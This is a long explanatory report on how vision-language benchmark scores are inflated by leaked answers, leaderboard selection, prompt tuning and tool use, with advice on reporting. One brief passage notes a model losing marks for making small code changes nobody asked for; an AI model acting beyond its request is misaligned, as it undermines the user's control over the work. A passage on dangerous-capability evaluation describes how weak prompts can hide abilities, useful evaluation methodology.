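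Since the release of its answers in February 2026, MMMU's test split has depended on trust, as the 180 Ongiini items will.

Releasing answers also makes it more likely that models will train on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. The study covered 20 benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their rankings changed.

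### The winner's curse on leaderboards

The top score on a leaderboard is too high on average, even if the test set is secret and nobody has tuned anything, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Choosing the best of several prompts inflates a score in the same way. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

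Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and had 173 entries when they downloaded the results. For that benchmark, their method works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
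3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than one on 268.

The result is an estimate of how much luck has added to the leader's score. The ordinary version of the method draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, which is 500. That version can fail when the top entries are nearly tied, so this one draws fewer.

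On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared first place with 79.2 percent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also found that the two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the random draws, and the third-place entry in 26.4 percent. They concluded that the benchmark could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

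The inflation varied widely across benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The two largest corrections are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. A large lead also reduces the inflation, as it does for prompts.

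To check the method, the team ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's score was too high by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and was off by 0.7 points after it. Both figures are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. The method corrects only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains. It can't detect contamination or tuning, and Xu and colleagues warn that it may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

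MMMU was not among the 14 benchmarks, but the same effect could have influenced its main results table, which includes many of the models with the highest validation scores. The effect probably explains only a few tenths of a point of the gaps between these models' validation and test scores. The validation scores supplied by developers ranged from 33 to 55 percent, so a point or two of luck would rarely have decided which models came near the top.

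### Which scores developers report now

Recent MMMU scores still often come from the validation split. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, has two separate pages for this split. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first on *MMMU (validation)* with 80.7 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B ranks first on *MMMUval* with 80.6 percent. The difference is about one question out of 900, far too small to show which model is better.

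*Learning to Look* (November 2026) used only 425 of the 900 validation questions. Its starting model scored 55 percent on them, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

Some evaluators may not know that they can now score the test split themselves. EvalScope's documentation cites the need to submit test predictions for scoring as a reason to use validation questions. In MMMU-Benchmark's own instructions, one line says the test answers are public and the next says the team is withholding them.

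Developers have also moved to MMMU-Pro. LLM Stats lists MMMU-Pro scores for 42 models, all reported by the developers and none verified. GPT-5.4 has the highest, at 81.2 percent. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, measured 87.5 percent for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Vals AI used the four-option version of the questions, and OpenAI may have used the harder version with up to ten options, so the six-point difference is weak evidence about the accuracy of either score.

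Vals AI tested every model on MMMU-Pro with the same reasoning prompt. As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the ranking with 90.6 percent, and six other models were within 2.3 points. The company estimates a standard error of about one point, so the order of these models is uncertain. It has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum. Vals AI also notes that the leading models have passed the 88.6 percent scored by the best human experts, but those experts answered MMMU's validation questions, not MMMU-Pro's.

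## One prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

An evaluator comparing two models must decide whether to use the same prompt for both or choose one for each, and how extensively to search for prompts. These decisions can change which model scores higher, even on questions that were not used to choose the prompts.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to give every model the same prompt, as Liu and colleagues did for MMBench. It takes little effort, and no developer can gain an edge by tuning the wording. HELM, a framework for evaluating text models, usually follows this policy too. Its creators wanted models that work without "model-specific incantations", according to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025).

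A shared prompt favours models that handle its wording and answer format well. On MMBench's public questions, MiniCPM-V led Qwen-VL-Plus by 70.9 to 64.5 percent when a program searched the replies for an option letter. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4 match the replies that the program couldn't parse to options, and Qwen-VL-Plus led by 79.5 to 75.4 percent. The prompt was the same both times, but Qwen-VL-Plus had answered in free text more often.

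Another policy is to use each developer's default prompt, as MMMU did in 2023 where one existed. This avoids giving a model unfamiliar instructions, but it favors developers who tuned their default on the benchmark. A model may score lower than it could if its developer wrote the default for another purpose.

Evaluators can also try the same set of prompts on every model and keep the best for each. *ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) did this for 18 open vision-language models answering questions about charts. Every model scored best with one of four templates, though more than ten others were tried. Two of the four differed mainly in whether "yes" or "no" came first, because models that couldn't read a chart tended to pick the first option.

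The team chose each template by its score on the benchmark and mentions no separate questions for choosing. That should have inflated the scores only slightly, because the yes-or-no part has 8,400 pairs of statements and, by the earlier formula, luck would add about a point at most. A bigger concern is that the set of templates may contain no suitable prompt for some models. ChartVLM kept giving numbers or phrases when asked for yes or no. On common chart types, it scored 8.0 percent on the yes-or-no questions and 43.7 percent on the numerical ones.

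The fourth policy is automatic optimisation with an equal budget. For each model, a program writes new prompts, tests them on labelled questions and keeps the best. The number of questions and steps is the same for every model. This policy favours models whose accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, and models for which the program happens to work well.

### A ranking that reverses twice

Suppose an evaluator has four prompts and two models, A and B. The invented figures below represent true accuracies, so chance doesn't affect them.

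| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give only the letter | 62% | 58% |
| 2. Reason first, then give the letter | 60% | 68% |
| 3. Describe the image, then give the letter | 61% | 56% |
| 4. Reply in JSON | 61% | 54% |
| Average | 61% | 59% |

Model A's developer recommends prompt 3, and model B's developer recommends prompt 2. An automatic search with the same budget for each model finds new prompts, one for each model, that raise accuracy to 70 percent for A and 69 percent for B.

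| Policy | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 for both | 62% | 58% | A |
| Each developer's default | 61% | 68% | B |
| Best of the four for each | 62% | 68% | B |
| Automatic optimisation | 70% | 69% | A |

All four results are correct. A is better for someone who will use a short, plain instruction, and B is better for someone willing to try a few standard prompts. With a full prompt search, their accuracy differs little. *Promptception* reports a real reversal of this kind, between InternVL2.5-38B and GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro.

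The evaluator could also mix policies by accident. Using prompt 1 for A and the best of the four prompts for B would be harmless here, because prompt 1 is A's best. But running the automatic search only for A would turn A's six-point loss to B into a two-point win.

### The case for optimising first

Companies usually adjust the prompt before releasing a product built on a model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the business software company SAP, argue that companies should therefore compare models after optimising the prompt for each. They contrast this with the usual approach, in which evaluators expect a good model to work with any reasonable prompt.

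The study tested five unnamed models on eight text datasets, three public and five from SAP's own business tasks. A program called TextGrad used GPT-4o to criticise each model's answers and rewrite the prompt. TextGrad kept a new prompt only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions. The study then compared the model rankings before and after optimisation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical.

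| Dataset | Test items | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 833 | 0.40 |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | 0.00 |
| Digital Assistant Routing | 158 | 0.95 |
| Copilot Help Docs | 61 | 0.53 |
| Copilot Consultancy | 74 | −0.40 |
| EDDE (data from delivery notes) | 96 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | 0.23 |

Five models form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.23 means roughly six pairs kept their order and four reversed. When the team also optimised the solved examples in the prompt, the mean tau over the three public datasets was 0.36.

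The test questions were separate from the ones used to optimise the prompts, except in text-to-SQL. That task has only 56 items, and the team tested on all of them, including the 47 used for training and the 7 used for validation. The published MMLU scores also appear to contain figures copied from GSM8K, so readers can't check the tau for MMLU. Leaving it out barely changes the mean tau, which becomes 0.21.

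Tau can be low even when optimisation made little difference. On OpenbookQA, four of the five models started between 95.0 and 97.4 percent, where the standard error is about 0.8 points. A different set of questions could have changed the order of those four even with the same prompts. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and did not measure how much the order would vary by chance. They also write that optimisation raised the top score on every dataset, but on OpenbookQA the top score with rewritten instructions fell from 97.4 to 97.2 percent.

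Some of the changes are much too large to be due to chance. Model D rose from 81.3 to 93.0 percent on GSM8K, moving from joint third to first. Model B rose from 24.6 to 73.1 percent on EDDE, where the new prompt stopped it from returning empty values for some documents.

Part of Model D's gain came from how answers were marked. In one problem, the correct answer was 91 and the model ended with "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years". The marking program took the last number in the reply, 10, and marked it wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, which fixed this error. A better parser would also have fixed it for all five models, without any prompt search.

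### How much of the gain needs a search

Aali and colleagues compared six text models on seven benchmarks using HELM's standard prompt and four alternatives. Only two of the alternatives were zero-shot. One put the same instruction in a more structured template, and the other also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The remaining two used optimisers to choose up to three solved examples, and one of these optimisers, MIPROv2, also rewrote the instructions.

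Models gained an average of 6 points when each used its best prompt, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over all seven.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
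| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The optimisers used only training and validation data, but the "best-performing prompt" for each model seems to have been chosen by its test score. The step-by-step prompt alone gained 5.7 points on average, so choosing the best method for each model added less than half a point.

Several of the reversals also appear when every model gets the step-by-step prompt. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini beat Claude 77.1 to 76.3 percent with HELM's prompt but lost 76.2 to 79.7 with the step-by-step prompt. On GSM8K, the same change took GPT-4o from three points behind Gemini to more than seven ahead.

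HELM's shared prompt did not ask for reasoning, but o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through problems anyway, so the prompt lowered its scores less than those of the other models. The effect was largest for Qwen3 4B, which trailed Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro by 20 points with HELM's prompt and by about two with the step-by-step prompt. With the best method for each, the two models were level, although Llama is about 18 times as large.

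These results support improving the shared prompt more than searching for a separate prompt for each model. Asking for reasoning needs no labelled questions and added only 164 tokens to each prompt, compared with about 1,800 for MIPROv2. A shared prompt that asks for reasoning may not work as well for vision-language models, because some weaker ones lose accuracy when asked to reason, as VILA did on MMMU-Pro.

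### Optimising prompts for questions about images

Most of the evidence on how prompt optimisation affects model rankings comes from text tasks. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for four vision-language models, but their aim was to compare optimisers rather than models. For each benchmark, they gave every optimiser the same 150 training questions, 150 validation questions and 20 steps, and averaged the results on the full test set over three runs. The prompts had a slot for solved examples, so the scores may not be zero-shot.

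Ordinary optimisers see the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, but never the image. The team's method, CMVF, adds the image in four steps:

1. Run the model on the training questions and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Have a stronger vision-language model describe what matters in each of those images, without seeing either answer.
3. Have the stronger model compare its descriptions with the mistakes and list what the weaker one keeps missing.
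4. Rewrite the prompt to cover those points, and keep the version with the highest validation score.

The resulting prompts read like checklists, and those for charts instruct the model to read the axes, units and legend before comparing values. With CMVF, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 75.0 percent over eight benchmarks, three percentage points more than with the next-best optimiser.

Although the study wasn't about model rankings, its figures show that the gap between two models can depend on the optimiser, even when both get the same budget. With an optimiser called REVOLVE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.2 percent and LLaVA-1.6 averaged 54.7. After the team added image descriptions to a similar optimiser, both averaged 58.5.

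An optimiser can also fail completely on one model. These are the ChartQA scores of two of the models.

| Optimiser | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | 78.0% | 56.3% |
| DSPy | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| TextGrad | 78.6% | 54.4% |
| REVOLVE | 75.1% | 57.5% |
| OPRO | 25.1% | 54.2% |
| CMVF | 81.4% | 56.1% |

OPRO's score for Qwen3.5-4B had a standard deviation of 28.4 points over the three runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. An evaluator who used only OPRO would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, despite giving both models the same number of questions and steps. The main table omits the starting prompt, so it can't show how the models would have ranked without optimisation.

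### When one entrant tunes harder

In *One prompt is not enough* (May 2026), Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested what happens when a single developer tunes its prompts. They studied embedding models, which turn text into vectors much as CLIP's text network does. MTEB, the main leaderboard for these models, uses one prompt per task, which developers can supply themselves.

One study tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each dataset. The default prompts gave unusually low scores in some cases and unusually high scores in others. Three models in the BGE family had published scores near the bottom of the range across prompts on some tasks, while Qwen3's published score on a search task was unusually high. For most models, published scores were above the median across prompts more often than below it.

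The researchers then gave bge-large its best prompt on every dataset and left the other models on their default prompts. This change alone moved bge-large from fifth to third overall, ahead of e5-large. They chose the prompts using the benchmark scores themselves, as a developer with access to the test data could, so some of the gain may be luck.

In a more extreme test, one model got its best prompts and all the others got their worst. Any of the six could then come first, including bge-small, which ranked last with the default prompts. No leaderboard works like this, because developers control only their own prompts. But someone who chooses every model's prompts for a comparison could produce a similar result. The study covers small models and English text, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and data.

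Trying more prompts for one model than for another would create a false gap between their scores even if every prompt were equally good. By the earlier estimates for MMMU's validation split, a developer who tries 61 similar prompts for its own model and 2 for a rival's gives its own model an average advantage of 1.3 points if it reports validation scores. Scoring the chosen prompts on fresh test questions would remove this false advantage while preserving any gain from a prompt that is really better.

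What counts as an equal budget isn't obvious, either. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, with chess positions written as text, in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per answer and cost $1.92 per thousand calls, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote 14 tokens and cost $0.17. For the same money, an evaluator could make about 11 times as many calls to Flash Lite as to Luna.

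The evaluation used 559 puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. The table gives average test accuracy for three of the models with the starting prompt, with COPRO (which rewrites only the instructions), and with whichever optimiser did best.

| Model | Starting prompt | COPRO | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 29.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
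| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 32.7% |

Flash Lite rose from third to first, but its final lead over Muse Spark was only about six puzzles. No optimiser found a better prompt for Luna, and an optimiser that added solved examples cut Luna's accuracy to 23.2 percent.

Flash Lite's new position also depends on whether the evaluator allows solved examples in prompts. These examples made up about 78 percent of the text in its best prompts. With COPRO, an optimiser that adds no solved examples, Flash Lite stayed in third place. Under a zero-shot rule, the models would therefore have kept their original order, at least with COPRO.

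### Prompts that users don't have

The main argument against optimising each model's prompt before evaluation is that ordinary users don't do this. They type a question in their own words, without testing 20 versions on 300 labelled examples, so few of them will get the accuracy measured with an optimised prompt. Users who rely on a ranking based on such scores could also choose a model that needs carefully worded prompts, when another would have done better with the prompts they write.

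Many users can't run a prompt search because they have no labelled questions. Sadjoli and colleagues used up to 200 training and 300 validation examples to optimise the prompts with solved examples. A company with past records may have that many, but someone with a new task usually doesn't.

Borrowing a prompt from someone else's search is an uncertain substitute for running one. In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues gave each model prompts optimised for other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations and fell in 16. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the accuracy of five of the other seven models. Using it as the standard prompt for every model would have seemed neutral but given Flash Lite a considerable advantage.

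*Beyond the Answer* (2026) found similar limits with the optimiser GEPA. A prompt optimised for one model raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score from 50.0 to 61.1 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a hand-written step-by-step prompt on both benchmarks. The scores are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests each test had only 36 questions. If so, GPT-5.4-mini answered four more questions correctly with the optimised prompt.

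Prompts transferred between models more successfully in the vision-language study. Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher with CMVF prompts optimised for three other models than with prompts that TextGrad had optimised for Qwen3.5-4B itself. Advice such as checking a chart's axes may help any model, but a prompt that corrects one model's recurring formatting errors probably won't help other models.

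A gain on a benchmark may not extend to the wider task. Lesort and colleagues took three models that had become better at chess puzzles with optimised prompts and had them play short games from standard openings against a chess engine. The optimised prompts did not significantly reduce the average severity of the models' mistakes in these games.

### What the comparison is for

The choice of policy depends on what someone will do with the result. Predicting a model's accuracy in ordinary use requires averaging its true accuracy over the prompts people actually write. A company choosing a model needs to know each candidate's true accuracy with the best prompt the company can find using its own data and budget. If it plans to spend a day on the prompt, it should spend about a day finding a prompt for each candidate before comparing them.

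To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs to know the maximum of A(m, P) over every prompt that someone might try. The evaluator can't try them all, so the best score found is only a lower bound on that maximum, apart from chance error. One success is enough to show that the model has the ability. Because a failure may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong prompt, the evaluation needs strong elicitation, which is a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

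Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50 percent on a test of a dangerous skill. If prompts mattered as much on that test as they did for Model B on the delivery notes, the model would score 25 percent with a plain prompt and 73 percent with an optimised one. If the developer tested only the plain prompt, the model would not get the extra safeguards, but someone intent on misuse would have reason to keep rewording the request until one version worked.

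Several rules that make ordinary comparisons fair are unhelpful in this case. Budgets don't need to be equal, because the evaluator isn't ranking models. Strict parsing is a mistake, since a person could read a correct answer that a program can't. The zero-shot rule is too restrictive, because a malicious user can include solved examples. Selection optimism matters less, since it makes a model look slightly more dangerous than it is, and the evaluator can repeat the test on new questions before acting on a borderline score.

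Strong elicitation also requires more than one search method. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 25 percent on ChartQA with OPRO but at least 75 percent with every other optimiser, so anyone using OPRO alone would have had reason to think the model could barely read charts.

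## Which claims a score supports and how to report it

People use benchmark scores to support at least five claims about a vision-language model. The table lists the evidence each claim needs and whether a zero-shot score from a prompt tuned on validation data provides it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a tuned zero-shot score provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with this prompt | The prompt's score on questions that played no part in choosing it | Yes, if it comes from an untouched test split |
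| Accuracy with a typical prompt | The average over many reasonable prompts | No, it is usually too high |
| Best elicited accuracy | A serious search over prompts, tools and settings | Only as a lower bound |
| Accuracy on a task with no labelled data | A prompt chosen without labels from that task | No |
| Usefulness in practice | Tests on the work itself, under normal conditions | No |

Even with one prompt, accuracy can mean accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on similar questions in general. In AI 800-3, its statistical guidance on benchmark scores, the US standards agency NIST notes that the two may differ and need separate calculations, as ExecutiveGov reports. On a fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's replies, and running the test more often reduces it. An estimate of accuracy on similar questions in general also depends on which questions the benchmark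 happens to contain, and repeated runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 ten times on each of 70 scientific computing tasks, and the standard error was still about four points (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026). On two thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded in either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of its runs, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks rather than from variation between runs.

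To estimate accuracy with a typical prompt, an evaluator has to choose a set of reasonable prompts before seeing any scores, then average the scores across all of them. Readers can't infer this average from a tuned score, because the gap between the best prompt and a typical one varies widely between models. On MMMU-Pro, the gap was about ten points for GPT-4o and one point for LLaVA-OneVision.

Best elicited accuracy can depend on the tools a model is given as well as on the prompt. On Chartography, a set of 100 tasks with specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6 percent without tools and 86.2 percent when it could crop the image and run code on it. Tools made little difference on GDP.pdf, which tests models on long professional documents. The same model scored 85.4 percent without them and 85.1 percent with them.

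An evaluator can simulate a task with no labelled data by choosing the prompt on all benchmarks but one, scoring it on the one left out, and repeating this for each benchmark. Rosenthal and colleagues similarly chose a layout on one dataset and used it on four others.

Users with a new task can also label a small sample. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends that researchers who use language models to categorise texts hold out a set of expert labels and set a target for agreement with them in advance, so that they know when to stop improving the prompt. With 100 labelled questions and an accuracy near 80 percent, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to show that accuracy on the new task is far below the published score, but too small to detect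 a loss of two or three points.

A model's usefulness depends on conditions that a benchmark may not reproduce. Anthropic gave its models the text extracted from a collection of old US Treasury documents, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1 percent on the harder questions. Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the same documents as images and measured 57.9 percent. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. A company whose records are scans should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure. Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistently a model works, a problem that Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raised for AI agents.

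### How the students were tested

Comparing a model with people adds the claim that it has reached the level of human experts. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject and could use textbooks but not search the internet. The paper reports 76.2 percent for the "worst" expert, 82.6 percent for the "medium" and 88.6 percent for the "best".

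Each expert figure, including "best expert", must combine students from different subjects, because no student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the scores were combined. The researchers most likely took the lowest, middle and highest scorer in each subject and averaged each group over the 30 subjects. Three groups formed at random would probably have differed by only about two points.

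If the team did sort the students this way, luck explains much of the spread. If a student would get 82.6 percent of such questions right in the long run, their score on 30 questions has a standard error of 6.9 points. When three such students take the test independently, the highest score will on average be about 5.9 points above 82.6 percent and the lowest about 5.9 points below. That gives 88.5 and 76.7 percent, which are almost the same as the published figures.

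Luck probably explains somewhat less than this, since the three students in a subject answered the same questions and some students are surely better than others. But the 88.6 percent would still be inflated by selection, just as the best prompt's score is. The middle figure, 82.6 percent, is a better guide to how a typical senior would do in their own subject.

### Did models and people have the same preparation?

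The students had some advantages over a model. Each answered questions only in their own subject, while a model has to answer all 900. They could also look things up, and a student with the right textbook might have found the answer at the back.

Seeing a benchmark's images in training can also give a model something like an open textbook. *Section 6*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), notes that a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images were in the model's training data, through textbooks and homework sites. The students were not allowed to search such sites during the test.

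Some models also had an advantage over the students in how the questions were presented. The MMMU team tuned these models' prompts on the validation questions, but the paper mentions nothing similar for the students, such as a practice round with answers or a choice of instructions. Its main text also doesn't mention a time limit or payment for the students, although both could affect how hard they try late in the test.

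The models and the seniors therefore had different preparation, and the differences don't all favour the same side. The scores support the modest claim that by January 2026 the leading models did about as well on these questions as seniors with textbooks did in their own subjects. Yue and colleagues warn against a stronger reading. They write that an MMMU score doesn't map directly to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a threshold some researchers use to define expert-level AI.

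A fairer comparison would use new questions. Before the test, each student would see the five solved development questions for their subject, and the evaluator would choose the model's prompt using only the 150 development questions from all subjects. The same marking rules would apply to the students and the model.

Tool use also needs careful reporting because it can change how a model compares with human experts. In *Section 6*, human experts scored 77.0 percent on a test of reading figures from biology papers. Mythos Preview scored 79.7 percent without tools and 89.0 percent with tools for cropping images and running code. Its lead over the experts is therefore about 3 or 12 points, and which to quote depends on what the experts were allowed to use.

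### What to report

The table lists what readers need in order to interpret a zero-shot score.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, including any system prompt | Nobody can repeat the test without them. |
| How many prompts the evaluator tried, and who wrote them | Selection optimism grows with the number, and developers may try more for their own model. |
| The labelled questions used to choose the prompt | Readers can check whether the same questions also produced the score. |
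| The split and version of the benchmark | MMMU's splits have different mixes of subjects, and MMMU-Pro comes with four or up to ten options. |
| The parser, and the share of replies it couldn't read | One model's saved MMMU replies scored 8.9 percent with one parser and 55.1 with another. |
| Any solved examples in the prompt | With examples, the test is few-shot. |
| Reasoning mode and effort | A prompt asking for reasoning added 12 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MMMU-Pro. |
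| Tools | They doubled Fable 5.1's score on Chartography. |
| Attempts per question, and how the evaluator combined them | Three attempts can produce three different scores. |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and the length limit | A model may run out of space before it states its answer. |
| Known exposure to the questions or task in training | The model may remember the answers or have practised the format. |
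| The scores of all the prompts tried | They show roughly what a typical prompt would give. |
| An interval that accounts for selection | An ordinary interval around the best of several scores is centred too high. |

It is easy to overlook how a score counts repeated attempts. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 108 office and web tasks. The model succeeded in 77.8 percent of all runs, but it solved 81.5 percent of the tasks at least once and 73.1 percent all three times. If a model has a 60 percent chance of answering a single question correctly, then in three independent attempts it has a 94 percent chance of at least one correct answer (1 − 0.4³) and a 22 percent chance of three correct answers (0.6³).

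Reports should also state which model answered, since it may not be the one being evaluated. Claude Fable 5, for example, has safeguards that block some prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps sent blocked prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one of the apps recorded the switch only in a separate log. The API returned a refusal for the same prompts. An evaluator could count the refusals as failures or let the older model answer, but in the second case the score reflects both models.

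An ordinary confidence interval accounts for prompt selection if the score comes from questions that weren't used to choose the prompt. Otherwise, a method such as SIREN can help. A comparison of two models needs a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. When both models answer the same n questions and score about the same, the standard error of that difference is roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

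### One result, reported twice

The following result is invented. A developer has tested its new Model X on MMMU, and a poor report might read:

> Model X sets a new state of the art on MMMU with a zero-shot score of 72.4 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for Model Y.

A good report of the same work would be longer:

> Model X answered 69.6 percent of MMMU's 10,500 test questions correctly (95 percent interval: 68.7 to 70.5). With equal weight for each subject, the score is 71.7 percent. Two of the developer's engineers wrote ten prompts, ran them on the 900 validation questions and kept the one with the highest score, 72.4 percent. The lowest score was 63.8 percent and the average was 69.1. The engineers fixed the prompt and the parser before their single run on the test questions. The prompt has no solved examples and asks the model to reason before giving a letter or a short answer.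 Model X ran at high reasoning effort, without tools, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and answered each question once. The parser takes the last stated answer and marks unreadable replies (0.4 percent) as wrong. The appendix contains all ten prompts and the parser's code. The test answers have been public since February 2026, and Model X's training data runs to June 2026. The developer removed exact copies of the questions from that data but did not search for reworded questions or copied images. Model Y, tested with the same ten prompts and the same selection rule, scored 69.3 percent on the test questions. The difference is 0.3 points (95 percent interval: −0.6 to 1.2), so this test does not show which model is better.

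Both scores in the poor report could be accurate. The 72.4 percent is Model X's real validation score, and the 71.0 percent might come from Model Y's own developer. But readers would conclude that Model X is ahead by 1.4 points, even though a test with equal tuning can't distinguish the two models.

The good report also explains why the test score is 2.8 points below the validation score. Weighting the subjects equally accounts for 2.1 points of the difference, and the other 0.7 could be due to selection optimism or chance.

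Readers of the good report who consider its ten prompts typical can use the average of 69.1 percent to estimate accuracy with a typical prompt. They also know that Model X can reach about 70 percent on the test questions with a tuned prompt, and that nobody has yet tried it with tools. They still don't know how it would do on a task without labelled questions, or whether it would be useful at work.

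### What Anthropic and Vals AI disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers many items on the list. Its standard setup is maximum reasoning effort, default sampling settings and an average over five runs. For each image benchmark, the card describes the tools and names any model used for grading.

Anthropic also describes its changes to benchmarks. BenchCAD asks models to write code that recreates a mechanical part from pictures. Anthropic found that a typo in the original prompt had swapped all four camera positions and corrected it, and the benchmark's public code now includes the fix. Anthropic also scored the last block of code in a reply instead of the first, and used a random 1,000 of the 17,900 parts. For GDP.pdf, it replaced the judge model and reported the average share of criteria met instead of the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion.

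In two cases, Anthropic disclosed the results of trying an alternative prompt. On a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 lost marks for making small changes that nobody had asked for. An instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but Anthropic reported the score with the official prompt. In the other case, from the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether its models refuse to write malicious code, with and without a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious. It reported the better result for each model, which is prompt selection, and the table shows which version each model used.

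The main omissions concern prompts. The section on image benchmarks in the September card doesn't include any, whereas Mistral's 2024 report on Pixtral does, and it doesn't give the number of prompts the company tried. For Chartography, Anthropic states that the tasks and accepted answers match the public version, but doesn't mention the instructions that accompany each question. The phrase "default sampling settings" is also of little use to a reader who doesn't know the defaults.

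MMMU-Pro is not among the image benchmarks in the September card. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic left it out of the Mythos Preview card because of the images in the training data. For a chart benchmark with the same problem, Anthropic wrote new versions of the questions. Mythos Preview scored 85.1 percent on those and 83.2 percent on the originals, so remembering the originals probably helped it little. For MMMU-Pro, writing new questions of equal difficulty was too hard.

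Leaving the score out avoids publishing a misleading number, but other evaluators continued to publish theirs. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 89.31 percent for that model in June. If Fable 5 trained on the same images as Mythos Preview, some of this score may come from memorization, and the leaderboard alone would not warn readers of that.

The page gives the temperature (1), the output limit (128,000 tokens) and the reasoning effort (maximum). Vals AI also names the source of its prompt, MMMU's original code repository. But the results page calls the benchmark "MMMU", although the questions come from MMMU-Pro, so readers could mistake the score for one on the original benchmark.

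The score's margin of ±0.74 points is the standard error for 1,730 questions at that accuracy, so a 95 percent interval would be about twice as wide. The margin reflects chance variation in which questions were chosen, but not the effect of using another prompt.

### Official and academic guidance

The most detailed official advice on choosing prompts comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, advises outside evaluators of language models to adjust prompts and settings on different data from the questions whose results they report. The guide calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

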